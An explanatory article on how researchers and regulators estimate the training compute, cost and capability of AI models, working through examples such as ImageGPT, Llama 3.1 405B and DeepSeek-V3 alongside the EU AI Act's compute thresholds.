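# How estimates of AI compute, cost and capability are built and checked

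## What goes into an estimate of AI compute, cost or capability

Researchers estimate AI compute, cost and capability because the companies that know the true values have mostly not published them. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips do to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large quantities of data, or to run it afterwards. Cost is the money this takes. Capability is how well the model performs on tasks. Even the developer cannot measure capability directly and has only scores on particular tests, which somebody must combine into one figure. In each case, an estimator starts from a few published facts, fills the gaps with assumptions and does some simple arithmetic, and most of the error comes from the assumptions.

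### What developers and chipmakers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 questions about what they make public. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run of their flagship model used, and no other developer disclosed what its model cost to build. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on all nine questions about compute. AI21 Labs published a training-compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may deliberately withhold compute figures because they see compute as a competitive advantage, though IBM's full marks on the topic show that full disclosure is possible. They also observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least. That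 ranking of models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and chips, and it consists largely of estimates, so this observation depends partly on estimates too.

Developers often don't publish the information an outsider would need to estimate the total either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for basic model information, which includes model size. Even developers who let anyone download their models may not disclose how they made them. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no public sign of which chips were used to train over 40% of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, though its search relied on an automated classifier that may have missed some disclosures.

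Chipmakers do not consistently disclose exact sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, but Nvidia, the leading supplier, has given useful totals for its recent generations of chips.

### Who needs the figures

Forecasters want compute figures to tell how much of AI progress has come from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish these figures for this reason, and adds that they would help people anticipate new capabilities and give regulators something tangible to regulate.

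Regulators have since set legal thresholds based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) is presumed to be a general-purpose model. A model above 10²⁵ is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer must notify the authorities within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. These thresholds are useful only if someone can determine whether a model exceeds them.

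Even developers have to estimate for this purpose, sometimes before training has finished. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act allow them to use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, and require them to document their assumptions. Outsiders can seldom promise that accuracy. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database of models a confidence label. According to *Estimation*, its documentation of how it fills gaps in the data, the best label, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, "Likely" a factor of ten, and "Speculative" a factor of about thirty. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time.

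### The units

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chips commonly multiply and add in one step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP to match how chipmakers quote speeds. Some software tools count that step as one, so a careless estimate can be off by a factor of two. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second.

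Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of data that a model processes, usually words or parts of words. Training the most common type of language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so readers can estimate the training compute if the developer publishes both counts.

Where those counts are missing, an estimator may know something about the hardware instead. Peak speed is the largest number of operations per second that a chip can perform on paper. It appears in the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on the number format, since a chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. No training run sustains the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. In a training run, utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, and Epoch AI puts the usual range for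 large runs at 30% to 50%. (The same word can mean the share of a company's whole fleet that is in use, which is a different number.)

A GPU-hour is one GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, running for one hour. Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days, or 480 GPU-hours. Chips improve quickly, so a GPU-hour now provides far more FLOP than it did ten years ago.

To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Like all datasheet figures, H100e can mislead because chips with the same peak may perform differently in practice.

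Even when a developer discloses a figure, it may need to be converted into another unit. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years, and it reported that capacity as electrical power, about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million (the range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value).

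### A short derivation chain: ImageGPT

The steps from 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e form a derivation chain, a sequence of inputs and operations that leads from stated facts and assumptions to a final figure. Each input is either a stated input, which the estimator takes from a source, or an adjustable input, which the estimator has to choose because no source gives it.

An older and much smaller model makes a convenient example. In 2020 OpenAI trained a series of models on images instead of text, feeding them pixels one after another. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the announcement of this work, puts the training time of one of them, the 1.4-billion-parameter iGPT-L, at "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI turned this into FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* goes through the steps:

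2,500 V100-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Input | Value | Where the value comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | about 2,500 V100-days | OpenAI's announcement | stated |
| Seconds in a day | 86,400 | definition | constant |
| Number format | 16-bit (FP16) | Epoch AI's inference from the date, the developer and the model's size | adjustable |
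| Peak speed | 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s | Nvidia's datasheet, in the row for that format | stated, once the format is settled |
| Utilization | 0.3 | Epoch AI's choice | adjustable |

OpenAI reported only the chip time, so Epoch AI had to assume the number format and the utilization. The format determines which peak speed the estimator takes from the chip's datasheet. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company training a large model in 2020 had enough money at stake to want the faster format and the engineers to use it. It then assumed 30% utilization, the bottom of its usual range of 30% to 40%, because a V100 reaches its 16-bit peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s only when the dimensions of the network's layers suit the chip's specialised circuits. The utilization assumption therefore depends on the format, and anyone who changed the format would need to reconsider both.

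Some adjustable inputs affect the estimate more than others. Raising utilization to 0.4 gives a total of 1.08 × 10²² FLOP, and raising it to 0.5 gives 1.35 × 10²², still well within a factor of two of the original answer. A wrong guess about the number format can change the result more. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the specialised circuits, and Epoch AI estimates that these omissions could change the answer by a factor of four.

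A stated input can also be doubtful. OpenAI gave iGPT-L's training time as "roughly" 2,500 days, and if it rounded to the nearest hundred, the error is at most 2%. A bigger problem is that OpenAI reported results for iGPT-L at two image resolutions but gave only one training time. The higher resolution takes more computation per image because the pixel sequences are longer, and it is unclear whether the 2,500 days covers one version or both.

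Estimates of other quantities have the same structure. To estimate the number of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models, mostly using the company's remarks on its earnings, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. For a capability estimate, the stated inputs are test scores, and the estimator chooses which tests to include and what curve to fit to the scores.

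### The order of work

An estimator first has to decide what to count, because definitions of "training compute" differ. Epoch AI counts the main training run and any pretrained model that went into it, and records later fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) in a separate column of its database. California's threshold includes fine-tuning. For models that may carry systemic risk, the European Commission also has developers count the compute used to produce any unpublished synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission does not require developers to count failed experiments or safety testing. One model can therefore have several correct totals, and two estimates that seem to conflict may use different definitions.

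A cost estimate depends on which expenses and what period it covers. Wan and colleagues report that IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing, so an accurate calculation from chip-hours alone could still fall far short of IBM's figure. A company's research budget is different from the cost of a model, since much of it goes on experiments that never become a product. Epoch AI compared research spending with the cost of final training runs at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, using the companies' stock-market filings for the research spending. The filings did not cover the whole of 2025, and the twelve months Epoch AI could use for MiniMax began a quarter later than those for Z.ai.

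Once the quantity is fixed, the estimator builds the chain of calculations and lists every input, including those, like the number format, that aren't factors in it. The estimator then ranks the sources, because a developer's own statement of its chip time deserves more trust than a newspaper's account of it. Each uncertain input gets a range instead of a single value, and the estimator carries the ranges through to the result. Varying the inputs one at a time shows which ones affect the result most, so the estimator can spend any remaining effort on those. For ImageGPT, pinning down the last hundred V100-days would be a waste of time while the format is still a guess. Finally, the estimator checks the result against other evidence.

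### Two meanings of cross-validation

People who check estimates use "cross-validation" to mean two very different procedures. One is a cross-check, which compares two figures for the same quantity reached by different methods. Epoch AI did this for a few models whose developers had published enough to estimate compute both by counting operations and from chip time, and the two answers never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This suggests the methods work, but the models were unusually well documented, so the agreement is weaker evidence for cases where half the inputs are guesses.

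The other procedure is a held-out test, which fits a statistical model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. It applies when an estimate relies on a fitted curve. For example, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, when almost nothing about a model is public. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would explain the undocumented model's score. It then leaves out some of the scores to see whether the estimates remain reasonable.

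Held-out tests and cross-checks catch different mistakes. If every compute figure used to fit the curves were double the true value, the held-out scores would lie as close to the curves as before. The test would miss the error, and every compute value inferred from the curves would also be doubled. A cross-check against chip time could expose the error, provided that the chip-time estimate did not depend on the same inflated figures. But a cross-check on one model may succeed by luck, whereas a held-out test covers many data points.

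Neither procedure prevents researchers from using an estimate for the wrong purpose. For example, compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores will seem to show that compute predicts benchmark scores. Epoch AI therefore marks such entries in its database so that researchers studying that relationship can exclude them.

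## Estimating the compute used to train one model

The ImageGPT estimate started from chip time because that was all OpenAI had published. If a developer instead gives the model's size and the amount of training data, an estimator can calculate how much arithmetic the training required. The two methods share almost no inputs, so each can be used to check the other. When a developer has published neither set of figures, an estimator has to rely mostly on the model's test scores, which support only a much rougher estimate.

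### Chip time

In the notation of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the chip-time formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilization. If the number of chips changed during the run, the estimator applies the formula to each period and adds the results. A figure in GPU-hours already combines N and L.

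Utilization is usually the least certain input. Developers can measure it, but outsiders have to guess from similar runs. Epoch AI's usual range is 30% to 50%, while *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20% to 60%. The guess heavily affects one of the Commission's own worked examples, "Model B", an image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. The Commission assumes 50% utilization without giving a reason. With a peak of 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the 10²³ line for a general-purpose model. At 40% utilization, it would be 8.6 × 10²², below the line.

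### Counting operations

The other formula needs no information about the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic used to train a neural network. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, most of the arithmetic is multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP.

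The backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, the chips calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them. They also calculate how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and use that result to work out the adjustment for the layer before it. Epoch AI explains that each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing because the chips do this only once for each large batch of tokens.

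Some parameters take fewer than the usual 6 FLOP per token. The first layer has no layer before it, so the chips can skip the second calculation there. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest, as Meta did when it connected its Llama 3 language models to an image encoder. A frozen parameter takes 4 FLOP per token, according to Erben and colleagues, because the chips don't have to calculate how to adjust it.

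D has to count each token every time the model trains on it. The Commission's "Model G" made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

P should include only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 60 billion for each token, using all 600 billion in the formula makes the answer ten times too high. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models.

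When Epoch AI has enough information for both methods, it prefers counting operations because that method doesn't require guessing the utilization. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the chip-time method for regulators, because the developers who report to them know their own utilization and are usually less secretive about chip time than about a model's design and data. Both recommendations are reasonable, since they are for people with different information.

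The operation formula can also reveal a bad chip-time estimate. The Commission's "Model H", a language model with 1 billion parameters, used 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission again assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6 × P × D to give the same result, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's examples. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% of their peak or the hours included other work.

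### Both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model from 2024, for an outsider to use both methods. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, a set of technical notes on the model, gives 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta's model card, the summary sheet released with the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training time and is reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* gives the H100's peak speed as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in the 16-bit format that Meta used.

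| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip time at full peak speed | 30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² | 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Implied utilization | 3.79 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.10 × 10²⁶ | about 35% |

The operation count matches Meta's budget, but this is weak confirmation because Meta probably used the same formula. The implied utilization, a more informative check, falls within Epoch AI's usual range, but Meta reports higher values: 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% when training on very long texts.

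Downtime explains part of the difference. Meta's percentages cover only the time when the chips were training, whereas the model card gives the total GPU time that training required. Over one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At 90%, a figure of 41% during training falls to about 37% over the whole period.

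The rest of the difference comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and 6 × P × D leaves most of that compute out. Erben and colleagues included it in a more detailed count and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula gives. Dividing this count by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time also gives 37%.

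The detailed count also depends on conventions. For a text of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA's figure is 9% above the simple formula. Erben and colleagues found a difference of only 7% for the whole run, even though it included the long texts. This is probably because NVIDIA counts the full attention calculation, while Erben and colleagues count only the necessary part. About half of the full calculation is unnecessary because a token can draw only on the tokens before it.

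The match at 37% shows that Meta's token count, chip-hours and training speed are consistent with one another. It is not evidence that 6 is the right multiplier, because developers calculate this kind of utilization from an operation count.

An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could have made a reasonably good estimate. Utilization of 30% gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 50% gives 5.5 × 10²⁵, so any value in Epoch AI's range puts the model well above the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Relying on press reports could have led to errors. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million GPU-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens. The first number is the total for all three Llama 3.1 models. The second comes from a calculation Meta made before training to find the best model for its compute budget. Together they imply a utilization of 29%, which is low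 but not low enough to prove an error.

### Errors of a factor of two

Several mistakes double or halve the answer, and the Llama figures show which of them a comparison of the two methods would catch.

One mistake is to count each multiply-and-add step as one FLOP instead of two, which turns the 6 in the operation formula into a 3. Chipmakers count two when they state peak speeds, so Llama's implied utilization would fall to 17%, which should make an estimator suspicious.

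Another mistake is to take the wrong peak speed from the datasheet. Nvidia also advertises speeds for sparse calculations, in which half the parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero and the chip skips them. These speeds are twice as high, and an asterisk on the datasheet marks them. Ordinary training is dense, so the lower number is the right one. aarnphm's public notes on Llama 3 make this mistake, giving the H100's 16-bit peak as 1,978 × 10¹² FLOP/s, double the dense figure. This error too would bring the implied utilization down to 17%. But an estimator who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would get 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 4.4 × 10²⁵, with no low utilization figure to reveal the error.

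The number format also matters, because an H100's dense peak in 8-bit arithmetic is about 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, twice its dense 16-bit peak. If a developer trained in 8 bits and the estimator assumed 16, the chip-time estimate would be half what it should be. Many runs mix formats. When the formats run on the same chips and can't be separated, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

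The Commission counts all operations the same, whatever their number format. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in different formats. Under this rule, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach a legal threshold in about half the chip time.

To save memory, chips can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. The Commission lets developers leave this extra work out of the operation count, but measurements of what the chips did include it and can therefore be a third higher. Meta avoided the recalculation for texts of 8,000 tokens by fitting everything in memory.

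### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When neither the chip time nor the amount of data is public, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using fitted curves of score against compute. The curves are S-shaped because scores level off as they approach 100%, so the method works best on the steep part. Near the top, a difference of one percentage point may correspond to a very large difference in compute, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. It also considers what is known about the developer's hardware.

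Within a single family of models, compute can predict scores well. Before training its largest model, Meta predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The prediction was based partly on small models trained with at most 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the largest model's compute, and was only slightly too low.

Models from different developers are harder to compare, because a company with better data or methods may get the same score from less compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by using models of similar efficiency. When it estimated the compute of leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Llama 3.

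A developer can raise a model's benchmark score with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that went from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. Meta found that adding GSM8K's training questions near the end of training improved its 8-billion-parameter model's score by 24%, but made almost no difference to its 405-billion-parameter model's score. Estimating a small model's training compute from such a score would give a figure that is far too high.

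These estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because Epoch AI derives them from a curve already fitted to that relationship. Suppose the curve says that a score of 60% takes 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with unusually good data reaches 60% with half as much. The method would still assign this model 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it exactly on the curve. A researcher who then plotted score against compute would see a tighter relationship than actually exists and would miss the developer's gain in efficiency.

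### What counts as training

The European Commission uses two definitions of the compute that an estimate should include. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, it generally counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

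Only the second definition includes unpublished synthetic data and discarded samples, which can greatly increase the total. Suppose a model generates text, the developer keeps one token in ten, and a second model of the same size trains on the kept tokens. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. For each kept token, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter and generating ten tokens takes 20, for a total of 26. The total would be 8 if it included generation only for the kept tokens, and 6 if it left out generation entirely.

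Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data. They argue that other developers could reuse it, just as they reuse text written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed that text but exempted publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer reduce the total in the example from 26 to 6 by publishing the data.

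The Commission also exempts the training of parent models in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer might use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and then distil it into a small one that stays below 10²⁵, even though much of the small model's ability comes from the large one. Developers also need not count the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that grades another model's answers during training. As with failed experiments, the exemption leaves out compute used to produce the model, so the legal total can be much lower than what the developer actually used.

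The rules are stricter when a developer combines the parameters of existing models, because the Commission then counts the compute used to train each of them. Erben and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model built from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's rule the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would count only the largest amount, 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities.

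Erben and colleagues count a computation as training compute if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second criterion matters for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. They include the search because the program's current ability determined which positions it learned from.

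Training after the main run used to add much less to a language model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of this later training, teaching Llama 3.1 405B from example answers, added about 1% to the total. They estimate that later training made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained to reason at length. An estimate based only on the main run is therefore less reliable for newer models.

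The Commission says it may change its list of exemptions as the technology develops, but it does not appear to have done so yet. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the rules it describes match the July 2025 text. Its summary of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act mentions no change to the compute thresholds. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules.

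### The 30% margin and checking what developers declare

The Commission's 30% margin applies to the figure that the developer reports, so a model reported near a threshold could fall on either side of it. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The developer could therefore follow the accuracy rule and still misclassify the model. An estimate must be below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole margin to fall below the threshold.

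A margin of 30% is also tighter than the usual disagreement between methods. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's data, with one estimate in each pair based on chip time and the other on counting operations. On average, the two differed by a factor of 1.4. Developers should be able to do better because they have their own records, but if an outsider's estimate differs from a declared figure by 40%, the declaration is not necessarily false.

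Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product, to decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18% of each. Averaging reduces the effect of an error in one figure but doesn't remove it. If one figure is accurate and the other is twice as high, the mean is still about 41% too high.

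A regulator could also compare the two figures to check whether a declaration is plausible. Erben and colleagues would treat a disagreement of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer broke the rules. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this comparison can't reliably catch a developer who slightly understates the total. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy used in training, or look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute.

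None of these comparisons would detect a careful fraud if the developer supplied all the numbers. A company that halved both its token count and its chip-hours would produce two estimates that agreed, and the implied utilization would look normal. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest getting records from cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Those records would give an upper limit on the compute, but would be less useful if the developer owned the data centre or had divided the work among several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are also outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to legally require the records, or would have to rely on developers to provide them voluntarily.

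## Estimating cost and power from chip counts and prices

An estimator who knows how much chip time a training run took can multiply it by an hourly price to get the run's cost. But people use "training cost" for at least three different amounts. The rental cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by what a cloud company would charge per GPU-hour. The amortized cost is the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity it uses. The development cost adds staff, experiments and failed runs, and can be many times the rental cost of the same model.

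### The rental cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each stage of training and prices it at $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

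Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100, to comply with US export rules. It computes as fast as an H100 but has slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the total GPU-hours work out to about 57 days.

DeepSeek stated the GPU-hours but assumed the rental price of $2 an hour. The company mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, 2025), so it probably never paid this rent. The assumed price strongly affects the cost estimate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the model's size and a rule of thumb for the amount of training data to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's figure. But its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumed a price of roughly $1.16 an hour.

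Still, $2 an hour is a conventional rate for chips of this generation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 258,048 H800-hours and a cost of $0.53 million for one stage of training MiniMax-M1, or $2.05 an hour. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, it lists 2.1 million H100-hours but no cost. At $2 an hour, the cost would be $4.2 million.

DeepSeek's report says that its total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The calculation also omits staff costs and the cost of training an R1-series model that DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason.

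Outside estimates that include more costs are far larger. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, without publishing the full calculation. The $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million, but the two figures are compatible because they cover different things. DeepSeek priced 57 days' use of 2,048 chips, while Patel and colleagues priced the purchase of about 50,000. DeepSeek shares those 50,000 chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the chips also handle trading and customers' requests. The cost of developing V3 probably lies between $5.576 million and $1.6 billion.

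### What a training run costs the owner of the chips

A developer that owns its chips still has them when training ends, but they are worth less. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge the training run for that loss. They assume that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computing per dollar, at a rate that leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. Their formula is:

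Amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip when training starts × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. The 0.32 is the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept depreciating at its initial rate. The actual loss is slightly smaller, 28%, because depreciation slows as the value falls, but the difference is negligible for a run of a few months.

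DeepSeek-V3 can serve as an example if one assumes that each H800 cost $25,000 and was a year old when training started:

1. The server and the network raise the purchase cost per chip to $25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23, or about $50,400.
2. After a year, this hardware is worth 72% as much, or about $36,500.
3. The 2.788 million hours equal 318 chip-years. At 32% a year, the hardware loses about $3.7 million.
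4. Each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server and the cooling. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $0.3 million.

The total is about $4.0 million, compared with $5.6 million at the rental price. Renting usually costs more because the cloud company has to make a profit. For the models Cottier and colleagues studied, estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice the amortized costs. But both methods gave almost the same growth rate, a factor of 2.4 or 2.5 a year from 2016. Someone who wants the trend can therefore use either method, as long as they use the same one throughout.

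Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had an amortized cost of $40 million but that buying the hardware cost $800 million. The larger figure is more useful for judging who could afford to train such a model, since a company that buys its chips needs the money before training starts.

Estimates for Google's models are less certain because Google doesn't sell its TPU chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have cost about $12,100. As a compromise, they used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200, and their $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra depends on it.

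The rental and amortized estimates could be compared with reported costs for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortized estimate was $0.7 million. BLOOM, an open model, was publicly funded, and about $1.2 million of its grant can be attributed to the final training run, based on the run's share of the project's energy use. That figure fell between the amortized estimate of less than $1 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. Two models are too few to show which method is more accurate, and an hourly rate like OPT's may itself resemble a rental price.

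### Adding staff and experiments

Cottier and colleagues estimated development cost by multiplying the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to account for experiments, failures and later training. The developers of OPT-175B, for example, had estimated their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. The adjustment raised the estimate of GPT-4's amortized hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million.

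The estimate of staff costs started with the number of contributors that each developer listed, which was 284 for GPT-4. For most models, it was based on guesses that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the model and that a full-time employee cost $330,000 a year, including shares in the company.

Cottier and colleagues applied this method to four models from 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google listed 941 contributors and partly because Google's own chips are cheap. These shares are now historical, and the researchers warned against applying the staff share to later models.

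Newer evidence suggests that companies spend much more on experiments than a factor of 2.2 implies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' R&D compute that went to the final training runs of released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
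| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

All three ratios are above Cottier and colleagues' range. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's total includes basic research and unreleased models, whereas Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing one model. But multiplying the cost of a recent training run by 2.2 will probably greatly underestimate what the company spent on research.

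The shares are also rough. Denain and Wu converted training compute into dollars by calculating GPU-hours and assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. For the main training run, they assumed the chips achieved 15% to 35% of their peak speed. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, their article gives 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo models' research costs.

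### Recent spending at the leading companies

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is based on press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so part of it was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

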